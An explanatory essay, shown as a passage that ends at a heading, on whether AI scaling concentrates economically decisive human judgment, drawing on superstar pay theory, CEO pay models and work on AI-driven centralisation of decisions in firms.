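# Does AI scaling put economically decisive human judgment in fewer hands?

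## What the question asks and how concentration can be measured

Economically decisive judgment is human choice that determines where a large amount of work or capital goes. Examples are a finance minister setting a budget and a head of research choosing a laboratory's programme. As artificial intelligence (AI) does more of the work itself, each choice left to people about what to attempt, approve or stop determines more of the output. It is an open question whether those choices are also passing to fewer people.

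A research director at a materials company might have a thousand AI agents to assign, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. In one afternoon, the director alone picks one of ten candidate projects and postpones the other nine. The agents then do the reading, coding and simulation for that project. Ten years earlier, the same volume of work would have needed a large department, whose section heads would have made many smaller choices about what to pursue.

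AI scaling, meaning growth in the computing power, capability and number of running copies of AI systems, increases how much such a choice controls. Judgment becomes more concentrated only if people's shares of that control become more unequal, or if some people stop deciding at all. If a thousand people direct one agent each, and later direct a thousand agents each, every choice controls a thousand times as many agents, but each person's share of the total is still one in a thousand.

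### Prediction and judgment

Much of what people call good judgment is forecasting, and AI systems forecast well. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) therefore splits decisions into prediction, which uses available data to estimate how likely each state of the world is, and judgment, which is the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each state. A decision maker picks the action x with the highest expected value of u(x, θ), where θ is the uncertain state and a signal s, perhaps from an AI system, supplies the probabilities F(θ | s). In the paper, learning the payoff function u takes time and effort, whereas textbook theory treats u as already known.

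Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model puts the chance of fraud at 2%. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $500, and refusing an honest customer costs it $20 in lost goodwill. The expected cost is $10 for approving and $19.60 for refusing, so the bank approves. If the bank's managers decide that an annoyed customer costs only $5, the expected cost of refusing falls to $4.90 and the bank refuses. The prediction is still 2%, but the managers' changed judgment about the cost of annoying a customer has reversed the decision.

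The bank also shows how judgment can concentrate without any machine exercising it. Once someone has fixed the payoffs, software can apply them to every payment. This is what Agrawal and colleagues mean when they write that automation lets people encode judgment in machine behaviour. A policy team of five may thus replace the case-by-case discretion of several hundred clerks. The software need not decide better than the clerks for this to happen. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

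*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) later refined the idea of judgment by distinguishing payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgment, which is noticing that there is something worth doing. The research director needs opportunity judgment to think of the ten projects and payoff judgment to choose among them. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a worker spots the next improvement with probability γ, gains M from carrying it out, and stops the first time they fail to spot one. The expected total gain is γM/(1−γ), which is M for someone with γ of 0.5 and 9M for someone with γ of 0.9. A tool that doubles M adds M to the first person's expected gain and 9M to the second's. The gap between them doubles from 8M to 16M, while the ratio stays at 9 to 1.

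In 2019 the three economists assumed that only humans could exercise judgment. In their 2025 model, generative AI, which writes text and code, can also supply some of both kinds of judgment.

The late-2026 evidence on what agents can do comes largely from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.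 Results were weaker on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tests are close to METR's own line of work, and they don't show how well a model would choose among the director's ten projects.

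### Four things that can concentrate

Arguments about AI and concentration often switch between four quantities: pay for work, differences in productivity between workers, decision rights, and ownership. The last two are easy to confuse, but *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) distinguishes them clearly. A decision right is the right to decide on an action and take it, with the expectation that the decision will take effect. Ownership is a decision right together with the right to sell it and keep the proceeds. A machine operator, for example, may have the right to run and maintain a machine but not to sell it and keep the proceeds.

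Productivity gaps, pay gaps, decision rights and ownership can all change at once and in different directions. For example, a family firm might have a hundred analysts in ten teams, with each team's head choosing its projects. The firm brings in AI agents, and the weakest analysts now produce nearly as much as the strongest. As this productivity gap narrows, so does the pay gap. One director starts to choose the projects for all ten teams, so decision rights concentrate. The family then sells half its shares to several thousand small savers, so ownership spreads. Someone who looked only at the payroll would conclude that the firm had become more equal, and would miss that the ten team heads no longer choose their projects.

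In real firms too, production can concentrate in a few big companies while decisions within them spread out. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) found in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* that larger manufacturers leave significantly more decisions to their plant managers than smaller ones, because a chief executive has limited time. Productivity can also even out with no change in who decides. In a call-centre study discussed in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), an AI tool helped novices far more than experienced staff. But a novice who resolves more complaints per hour has no more say than before over what the company sells or whom it refunds.

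### Measures of concentration

Economists mostly use three measures for income and wealth.

- **A top share** is the fraction of the total that goes to, say, the highest 1%. It is easy to read, but it gives no information about how the rest divide what remains, or about how the top group divides its own part.
- **The Gini coefficient** is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person out of many has everything.
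- **The Pareto exponent**, α, describes the upper tail, where the number of people above a level x often falls in proportion to x to the power −α. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a whole distribution followed this law, the top 1% would hold 10% of the total at α = 2 and about 22% at α = 1.5.

A fourth measure, from political science, suits decisions better. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised it in 1979 to describe how fragmented a parliament is. Casal Bértoa's *Effective Number of Parties* calculates it by squaring each party's share of seats, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. According to Trinity College Dublin, a value of 4.14 means that the party system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size. The same formula gives an effective number of deciders if each party's share of seats is replaced with the share of work or capital that each person's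 decisions direct.

If 1,000 people decide equally, each has a share of 0.001, the squared shares add up to 0.001, and the effective number of deciders is 1,000. Suppose instead that ten of them make half the decisions, 5% each, and the other 990 split the rest equally. The ten contribute 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, to the sum of squares, and the 990 contribute about 0.00025. One divided by the total is 39.6, so decisions are as concentrated as they would be among about 40 people with equal shares. The table compares this case with three others.

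| How 1,000 people share the decisions | Top 1% share | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ten hold half, 990 share the rest | 50% | 0.49 | about 40 |
| One holds half, 999 share the rest | about 50% | 0.50 | about 4 |
| Ten hold everything | 100% | 0.99 | 10 |

The middle rows show why the effective number is useful. When half the decisions pass from ten people to one, the top share and the Gini coefficient hardly change, while the effective number falls by nine tenths. In the last row, dropping the 990 people who no longer decide anything from the population lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.99 to 0, because the remaining ten are equal, but the effective number stays at ten. This stability matters because AI may remove people from decisions altogether.

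The effective number also has faults. It is not a head count, and very different arrangements can produce the same value. Dumont and Caulier (2005) pointed out that it also misleads where one party has a majority. A shareholder with 51% of the votes, facing 49 others with 1% each, wins every simple majority vote, yet the effective number is 3.8. They propose replacing shares with measures of voting power, which gives an effective number of one in this case. The same problem arises in any company where one person can overrule the rest.

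### Why decision rights are harder to measure than income

Concentration of judgment is harder to measure than concentration of income, which employers report to tax authorities in dollars that are comparable across firms. No office collects reports on who decided what, and decisions have no common unit.

The records that exist show formal authority. Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2013), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, distinguish this from real authority, which lies with whoever has the information. In the model they describe, a boss who has not looked into a question can only rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposal. If she looks into one proposal in ten, she really makes about a tenth of the decisions, though the organisation chart shows her making all of them. Delegation inside a firm is also mostly informal, and a head office can take it back without changing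 the chart. Researchers have still used charts, for instance to count the managers who report directly to the chief executive, and have noted whether a firm runs its divisions as profit centres. Aghion and colleagues consider the profit-centre indicator rather crude and prefer to ask managers directly.

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen measured how much plant managers could decide without headquarters in almost 4,000 manufacturing firms across twelve countries, using telephone interviews that averaged 48 minutes. Interviewers asked plant managers about four things: how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and how far they controlled hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They scored the last three from 1, where headquarters decides everything, to 5, where the plant manager does. The scores depended heavily on follow-up questions. For example, a manager who needed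 sign-off to hire someone scored 4 if headquarters had never refused, and 3 if it agreed about 80% of the time.

To check the scores, the team interviewed a second manager at a different plant in 72 of the firms. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.513. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between plants, but a measure this noisy is much better suited to averages over thousands of firms than to judging single firms. The final index also ranks firms against each other and gives no shares, so nobody can calculate an effective number of deciders from it.

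AI agents widen the gap between formal and real authority. Suppose a manager approves forty agent proposals a day but has time to examine only four. The approval log shows forty human decisions, but the thirty-six unexamined proposals may in effect have been decided by whoever wrote the agents' instructions, or by no particular person.

### Four positions

Writers on the subject disagree about which of these quantities AI will concentrate, and their views fall into four broad positions:

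- AI multiplies the reach of the best judges, so that small differences in ability become large differences in pay and influence (economists call this the superstar effect).
- AI moves decisions to the centre of organisations, because headquarters can see and direct work that it once had to leave to people on the spot.
- AI spreads good judgment widely, by giving novices and small firms a quality of advice that only experts and large firms used to have.
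- AI replaces human judgment, the experts' included, and control stays with the people who own the systems and the capital.

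## The view that AI multiplies the reach of the best judgment

The first of the four positions rests on the superstar effect, an idea about pay that the economist Sherwin Rosen explained in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). His examples included comedians and classical soloists. Economists now apply the same reasoning to people whose decisions AI agents carry out.

### Rosen's theory

Two conditions produce the effect. One person's work must reach many buyers at little extra cost, as a pianist's recording does. And a larger amount of worse work must not be able to replace better work, just as two dull recitals don't replace one good one.

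Rosen modelled the second condition using the time an audience gives up. A concert takes up a listener's evening, and that time is worth the same to the listener whoever is playing. A performer of quality q can therefore charge p = vq − s, where v is the going price of a unit of quality and s is the value of the listener's time. In an invented example where v is $1 and s is $40, a performer of quality 100 can charge $60 and one of quality 110 can charge $70, so a performer who is 10% better can charge 17% more.

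The better performer also gains more from each extra seat, and so plays to a bigger audience. If the cost of reaching one more listener rises in proportion to audience size, profit grows with the square of the price, and the better performer earns 36% more. Broadcasting makes that cost rise much more slowly. If the audience then grows with the ninth power of the price, profit grows with the tenth power, and the same 10% advantage brings 4.7 times the earnings.

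Cheap reach also hurts weaker performers, because v falls as the best supply more of the market. When v is $0.50, the two performers can charge $10 and $15, and anyone with quality below 80 can no longer charge anything.

Pay varies more in jobs with a wide reach. In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho used US labour statistics to compare pay at the 90th percentile with median pay in several occupations. The ratio was 4.2 for actors and 1.4 for truck drivers, who can haul only one load at a time. But acting and driving differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that reach causes the difference in pay.

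Felix Koenig found a cleaner test in the spread of American local television in the 1940s and 1950s, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). Early stations had to film live and locally, and the government planned where and when they opened, so Koenig could compare entertainers in places with a new station to those in places still waiting for one. Television doubled the share of entertainers in the top 1% of US earners and cut the number of entertainment jobs by about 13%, with the heaviest losses among middle earners. These changes did not occur where the authorities had blocked a planned station, and the local effect disappeared once videotape moved filming to the national level.

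### From audiences to decisions

A decision's reach depends on how much work and capital it directs, much as a performer's depends on the size of the audience. Suppose a research director chooses projects 2% better than the next-best candidate would, so that the same work produces 2% more value. If the director's choices steer $10 million of work, that advantage is worth $200,000. If AI agents raise the amount of work to $10 billion, it is worth $200 million. An employer could then justify paying a premium a thousand times as large for the director, even though the director's ability hasn't changed.

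In such jobs, having more workers often doesn't make up for having less able ones, because an organisation has to settle on one choice. Autor (2026) calls this indivisibility in *Superstars & Mediocrities*: an employer can't combine many workers into one "super-worker" and has to assign somebody to the job.

*Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) extended the theory from pay to control. A top manager's talent affects the work at every level below, so putting more talented people at the top raises output by more than their advantage in talent. More talented managers also end up running disproportionately larger firms. On this theory, people with the best judgment therefore get more to decide as well as more pay.

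AI agents could extend a manager's reach without adding people to the chain of command. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a choice for institutions between a future in which people govern agents as "scalable levers for human intent" and one in which agents displace people.

### Matching talent to the size of firms

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, turned the superstar idea into a formula for chief executives' pay. In their model, a better executive adds a slightly larger percentage to a firm's value, so talent is worth most at the largest firm. For example, two firms might be worth $10 billion and $1 billion, and two executives might add 2% and 1%. Together the executives add $210 million if the better one runs the larger firm, but only $120 million if the better one runs the smaller firm. The larger firm can therefore outbid the smaller one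 for the better executive, and competition puts the best executive in the largest firm, the second best in the second largest, and so on.

The pay of the chief executive of the nth largest firm is then

w(n) = D × S(n\*)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

- S(n) is the size of the executive's own firm, which Gabaix and Landier measure as the market value of its shares plus its debt.
- S(n\*) is the size of a reference firm, in their case the 250th largest in the United States. It stands for how much other large firms can bid.
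- γ describes how an executive's effect grows with the size of the firm. At γ = 1, the same talent adds the same percentage at a firm of any size.
- α describes how fast size falls with rank. At α = 1, the tenth largest firm is a tenth as large as the largest. (This α is one divided by the Pareto exponent defined earlier.)
- β describes the spacing of talent. The gap between neighbours at rank n is proportional to n^(β−1), so with β at 2/3, neighbours at rank 1,000 are a tenth as far apart as neighbours at the very top.
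- D is a constant that combines how strongly talent affects a firm's earnings with how widely talent varies around rank n\*.

Their data suggest that α and γ are both about 1 and β is about 2/3, so pay depends on the reference firm's size to the power 2/3 and on the executive's own firm's size to the power 1/3. In any one year, a firm eight times as large as another pays its chief executive twice as much. But if all large firms become eight times as large, their executives' pay rises eightfold, because every firm gains more from a better executive and bids more for one. The two economists use this to explain why American chief executives' pay rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as the market value of large firms also rose about sixfold.

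The differences in talent behind these sums are tiny. If the 250th firm could replace its chief executive with the best in the country at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or $4 million for a firm worth $25 billion. Yet the best executive earns 530% more than the 250th, because at a firm twenty times as large the same 0.016% is worth $80 million.

The financial crisis tested the formula on new data. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat (2013), in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that the average value of the 500 largest US firms fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, while chief executives' pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. The formula fits some other periods and countries less well. American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese pay didn't keep up with the large rise in firm values during the 1980s. Gabaix and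 Landier suggest that firms in both cases promoted their own staff instead of bidding for outsiders. If so, superstar pay depends on an open market for talent as well as on reach.

In this model, if AI made every large firm six times as valuable, top executives' pay would rise sixfold, widening the gap between them and people whose work doesn't scale. But the best-paid executive would still earn 6.3 times as much as the 250th. Pay among executives becomes more unequal only if the biggest firms grow faster than the rest. If α rose from 1 to 1.2, for example, the largest firm would be about 750 times the size of the 250th instead of 250 times, and the pay ratio would rise from 6.3 to about 19.

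Pay could also become more unequal inside each firm. In an extension of the model to lower executives, a manager with an eighth of the chief executive's effect on the firm earns half as much as the chief executive. If AI agents let chief executives act directly on work that used to pass through section heads, the two groups' effects on the firm would differ more, and so would their pay.

### AI researchers as superstars

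AI laboratories are an early case, because their researchers both build AI agents and direct them. Ho argues in the Epoch AI essay that they meet both of Rosen's conditions. First, ChatGPT had almost a billion users when he wrote, all served by the same few models, so one researcher's improvement could reach all of them at once. Second, a shortage of computing power limits how many experiments the laboratories can run, so extra researchers can't make up for poor choices about which ones to run.

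Ho illustrates the second point with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar draws useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, he argues, because they find the same two insights.

The superstar's advantage depends on that overlap. If each very good researcher instead found a random two of the ten, two of them would together find 3.6 on average, more than the superstar. Koenig made the same point about entertainers, arguing that superstar effects don't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person. So the theory applies to research only where weaker researchers all miss the same things.

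*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) illustrates such a limit by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents can reach only those below a certain height. Extra agents empty the lower branches sooner but never reach the higher ones. Better researchers would differ from others in the same way if they could recognise ideas that the others never would. If both can recognise the same ideas and the better researchers are only faster, a laboratory can make up the difference by employing more of the others.

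Competition between laboratories raises what they will pay for top researchers. Ho describes the laboratories as racing to automate large parts of human labour, a prize that might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Raising the chance of winning a $10 trillion prize by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion, ten times the $100 million pay packages that Meta allegedly offered to OpenAI researchers. But if one laboratory's gain is mostly another's loss, laboratories can pay researchers more than their work is worth to society. Ho compares this to the fortunes that high-frequency traders spend on making trades slightly faster.

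Ho expects the effect to grow, because more people will use AI and each will use it more. He also expects research to become a matter of managing many AI agents, which would favour people with deep research intuition and years of experience managing research. These are the people in the earlier example whose 2% would apply to $10 billion of work.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that the leading firms were hiring a growing share of the AI specialists who changed employers. The matching model predicts this if those firms also have the most computing power for a good researcher to direct. But a famous name or a larger salary budget would also attract specialists, whether or not the firm made better use of their judgment.

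### Does high pay show better judgment?

Star researchers can earn a hundred times as much as a typical postdoctoral researcher in AI, but their judgment isn't necessarily a hundred times better. Defenders of the superstar theory agree, since the theory explains how small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay. Ho adds that if superstar effects explain much of the pay gap, an AI copy of a top researcher might speed up research far less than one would expect from the salaries.

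Showing that ability differs at all is harder. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, offers a rival explanation of fame, in which people prefer artists their friends also know, so early luck can make a star of one of several equally talented artists. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, shows that a few firms can take most of a market's earnings even where Rosen's conditions don't hold, and that small differences in quality may then not explain the large differences in earnings. High pay can also spread without any change in talent. Gabaix and Landier themselves calculate that if one firm in ten paid its chief executive twice as much as similar firms do, competition would roughly double the pay of all chief executives.

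Gabaix and Landier can put an upper limit on the difference in talent, but not a lower one. If a firm worth $25 billion declines to pay $25 million more for a better-regarded executive, its board must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to the firm's value. This limit applies to boards' estimates of talent, which they can base only on noisy records of past performance. Gabaix and Landier think true talent varies more than boards can see.

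The belief that one person has better judgment may be enough to concentrate decisions, even if it is wrong. A board that wrongly thinks one candidate is 2% better will still give that person the $10 billion programme. Concentrated control therefore does not prove that the best judges hold it.

### Trade secrets and team management

Star researchers are paid for more than their judgment. Ho points out that they know the results of expensive experiments that rival laboratories haven't run, and that many manage teams. A laboratory that hires one may be buying information that would cost a great deal to reproduce.

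The defenders have only a partial answer on trade secrets. Knowing which experiments failed helps a researcher choose the next ones, and this knowledge is worth more when the choice directs more computing power. But a secret can leak or go out of date, and anyone who learns it can use it. The part of a salary that pays for secrets is therefore poor evidence of lasting differences in judgment, and Ho counts it separately from the superstar premium.

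Proponents of this view have a better answer on management. In Rosen's model of authority, a manager's decisions are valuable because they affect the work of everyone below. Managing a team is therefore one way to apply good judgment to more work, and AI agents would enlarge the team. However, skill at motivating thirty people may not carry over to directing a thousand agents, so today's best-paid research managers may not gain the most.

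### Competition among equally good judges

An employer pays extra for the best candidate only to the extent that the next-best one is worse. If a second director is just as good as the first, the $200 million premium in the earlier example disappears, because either would take the job for less. If the second is 0.1% worse instead of 2%, the premium is at most $10 million. Ho acknowledges this in a note to the Epoch AI essay, citing the apple-picking model, in which each extra researcher of the same quality adds less than the one before.

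Gabaix and Landier's estimates suggest that talent has an upper limit and that few people come near it. Even so, the formula implies that pay at the top would fall by about 37% if the pool of potential chief executives doubled and the distribution of talent stayed the same. AI could enlarge the pool in this way if it taught more people to make good decisions.

The defenders can also reply that competition lowers the price of judgment without spreading the decisions among more people. If twenty equally good directors apply for one $10 billion programme, the winner may earn an ordinary salary and still decide how to use all the money. Pay would then be a poor guide to who makes the decisions. It would also matter less which candidate won, and the argument that the programme needs an exceptional judge would no longer be convincing.

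### When software can copy judgment

The argument also depends on good judgment staying scarce. If a laboratory could train a model to choose experiments as well as its best researcher does, it could run thousands of copies, and the researcher's judgment would no longer earn a premium, just as scribes' skill stopped earning one after printing.

The AI company Anthropic tests whether models can learn research judgment with TASTE, in which models predict which of two research proposals human researchers rated higher. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the 92 pairs, and on those pairs the researchers agreed 83% of the time. Developers can train a model on judgment that experts share to this extent. But a model that reproduced it perfectly would have learned the researchers' common opinion, and a superstar's advantage may lie in the cases where that opinion is wrong.

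Defenders reply that copying the easier part of judgment can raise the value of the rest. The mathematics of the apple-picking model shows how. If agents can reach a share λ of the possible improvements, the share still unfound after spending x_H on people and x_A on agents is

λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

where r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find improvements per dollar. Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do. The best plan is to spend only on agents until they have found about 93% of what they can reach, and to spend every further dollar on people.

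Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of agents to reach higher, so people's share shrinks over time. At λ = 1 the second term disappears, and since agents are also faster, the plan uses no people. The owners would then decide what to do with the copies, and the argument would become the fourth position.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, think that human judgment will probably remain integral to science and that AI's nearer-term promise is to augment it. Even if they are right, a good judge's reach depends on checking the agents' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this checking the binding constraint, because people's capacity for it doesn't grow with the number of agents. A director whose 2% advantage is worth $200 million on $10 billion of work can lose that amount through a single bad result that nobody had time to check.

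## The view that AI moves decisions to the centre of organisations

The second position is about information rather than talent. Organisations leave many decisions to people on the spot because those people know things that managers at headquarters don't. If AI can bring that knowledge to headquarters and make sense of it, the managers can make those decisions themselves, even if their judgment is no better than that of the people who used to decide.

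### Hayek's knowledge problem

The classic argument for making decisions locally comes from a dispute about socialism. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could have enough information. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, he wrote, but much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and almost everyone has some that others lack. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty.

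Hayek gave two reasons why a board can't simply ask for this knowledge. A board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, even when those differences matter for a decision. Circumstances also keep changing, so people have to act promptly on what they know. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though hardly any know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

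According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), economists later applied this argument about economies to firms. Jensen and Meckling held that a company should give authority to the people who already have knowledge that is hard to transfer, although it must then control how they use that authority.

AI weakens one of Hayek's reasons for decentralising decisions. Software can go through every receipt and message from every shop, so nobody has to reduce them to statistics first.

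### A head office and two cafés

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of a café chain. They assume "transformative" AI, which can do all the cognitive work people can, so the model applies more to a possible future economy than to the present one.

It builds on the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. The people who write a franchise agreement can't foresee every new competitor, or specify how hard a manager must work to learn what the neighbours like. Whoever owns the café decides what the agreement leaves open. In the model, the parties first choose who owns what, then decide how much effort to invest, and finally negotiate how to divide the proceeds. A manager who could run the café alone if the negotiations broke down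 gets a larger share, and so has more reason to invest effort.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. The managers can't form a partnership without headquarters. A manager joins before headquarters in half of the orders and adds only what that manager could earn alone. The manager joins second, after headquarters, in a sixth of the orders, and last in a third.

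Two numbers determine the result:

- **The coordination gain, λ,** is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- **Local autonomy, α,** is the share of the effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth $60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café, and $12 when she works alone, so α is 0.2. If she owns the café, she can expect a sixth of the $60 and half of the $12, or $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses the $6 that came from working alone, but coordination raises the $60 to $60 × λ, and a sixth of that is $10 × λ. (Her return from the orders in which she joins last is the same either way.) She therefore has more reason to invest effort under central ownership if λ is above 1.6. In general, the first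 proposition says that central ownership produces a larger surplus if

λ > 1 + 3α

People at headquarters always have more reason to invest effort when headquarters owns the cafés, so when this condition holds, everyone has more reason to. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At a λ of 1.4, the managers would invest less effort, but the extra effort at headquarters could still make up for it.

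The second proposition restates Hayek's argument. In it, each café is useless without knowledge that its manager can't hand over. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café brings no coordination gain, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. Central ownership then costs the first manager her $6 and gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, so local ownership produces the larger surplus.

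AI changes the result by making local knowledge transferable, the first of the paper's two channels. Software can infer from behaviour what skilled people know but can't put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gives current evidence that language models can work out experts' unspoken rules from their decisions and write them down as steps for novices. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the first proposition applies again. As Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, headquarters has unspoken knowledge too, which can travel outward.

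Local managers have good reason to resist sharing what they know. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, describe a wholesaler and a retailer who each hold knowledge that the other needs. The two firms split the revenue equally, so each bears the full cost of extra effort for half of the reward, and both hold back. If software gives the wholesaler the retailer's knowledge of local demand, the wholesaler can hire the retailer for just enough to cover the cost of the work, and effort rises to the efficient level. If they had previously shared a surplus of $300,000, it would rise to $400,000, but the retailer's share would fall from $150,000 to zero.

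Hayek wrote that a person's special knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it are left to him "or are made with his active coöperation". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave out these last words when they quote the sentence, but the words allow for a central decision maker who gets help. If a café manager reported on the neighbourhood every morning, headquarters could make the decisions without AI. But a manager who expects the retailer's fate may stop reporting, or stop learning, and knowledge of a neighbourhood soon goes out of date. Software that reads the till needs less cooperation but captures only what the till records.

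The propositions are also about ownership, and a chain can own every café while its managers still choose their menus.

### How much headquarters can process

The second channel is processing capacity. Even when local knowledge can travel, somebody at headquarters has to digest it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. Their third proposition therefore has N similar managers and a headquarters that can process only K of the N cafés. Central ownership produces a larger surplus if

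λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

The first factor, N/K, measures how thinly headquarters spreads its attention. The second reflects what managers lose when they no longer own their cafés. With two cafés and enough capacity for both, the condition is again λ > 1 + 3α.

In a chain of ten cafés with α at 0.2, the second factor is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process two cafés, the first factor is 5 and the threshold is about 6.2, so coordination would have to make effort more than six times as valuable. If AI raises that capacity, K, to 10, the threshold falls to about 1.24, and a 25% gain from coordination is enough. The size of the chain matters little if headquarters can process every café. With 1,000 cafés, the threshold would then be 1.2.

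This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. With λ at 3 and K at 2, the chain falls well short of 6.2, but central ownership might still be better. A lower threshold means that the model guarantees the advantage of central ownership in more chains, though central ownership may already have been better in some of them.

Much of the fall from 6.2 to 1.24 comes from a harsh assumption in the paper's equations that a centrally owned café adds nothing to what its manager and headquarters can earn together if headquarters has no time to attend to it, as if it had closed. If such a café instead kept its ordinary value and missed only the coordination gain, the condition would be λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N+1)/(N−1), and the threshold at K = 2 would be about 2.2.

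| Cafés that headquarters can process, out of ten | Threshold for λ when α = 0.2 | Threshold when α = 0.8 | Threshold when α = 0.2 and neglected cafés keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 | 1.24 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, because it can read hundreds of pages at once and search far larger stores of records. But AI could also raise α, and therefore the threshold, if it let a manager run a café without head office's buyers and accountants. The paper doesn't estimate λ, α or K for any real firm, so the model can't show which effect is larger.

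### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

The paper's main historical cases are two American retailers that centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, to run its shops from headquarters. The system used forecasts of customer traffic to generate instructions for staff on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and whether to call in extra workers. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Debbi Fields*, the chain had 425 stores by the late 1980s.

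Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, which let staff there follow each item's sales as they happened. In 1991 it added a system that automatically wrote each store's replenishment orders. Managers at headquarters, each responsible for a category of goods, decided what every store would stock and how much of it.

These cases show that a headquarters can use quite simple software to take detailed daily decisions away from hundreds of store managers. But cookie shops suit central control unusually well, because they all sell much the same things, every sale leaves a record, and a bad batch costs little. A research director who chooses among ten projects may wait years to learn whether the choice was right, and never learns what the other nine would have produced.

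The cases are much weaker evidence that centralising made the companies succeed, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't compare these companies with similar chains that left decisions to their stores. Walmart was taking business from local shops before it had its satellite network. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that its store in Independence, Iowa, sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year, while retail sales across the town rose by only $2.1 million.

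In 1993, after heavy debts and a recession, Mrs. Fields agreed to give its lenders nearly 80% of the company, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Forever Chipper*. Neither the debts nor the recession reflects badly on the software. A decade later, the company's successor was selling cookies and other snacks through 2,933 franchisees, according to Deseret News' *Retirement Sweet for Mrs. Fields*. Franchisees usually own their shops, so ownership had spread out again, though they may still have had to follow headquarters' rules.

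Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to rising concentration in American retailing, but a chain's share of national sales doesn't show who makes the decisions inside it. They caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

### What may keep decisions local

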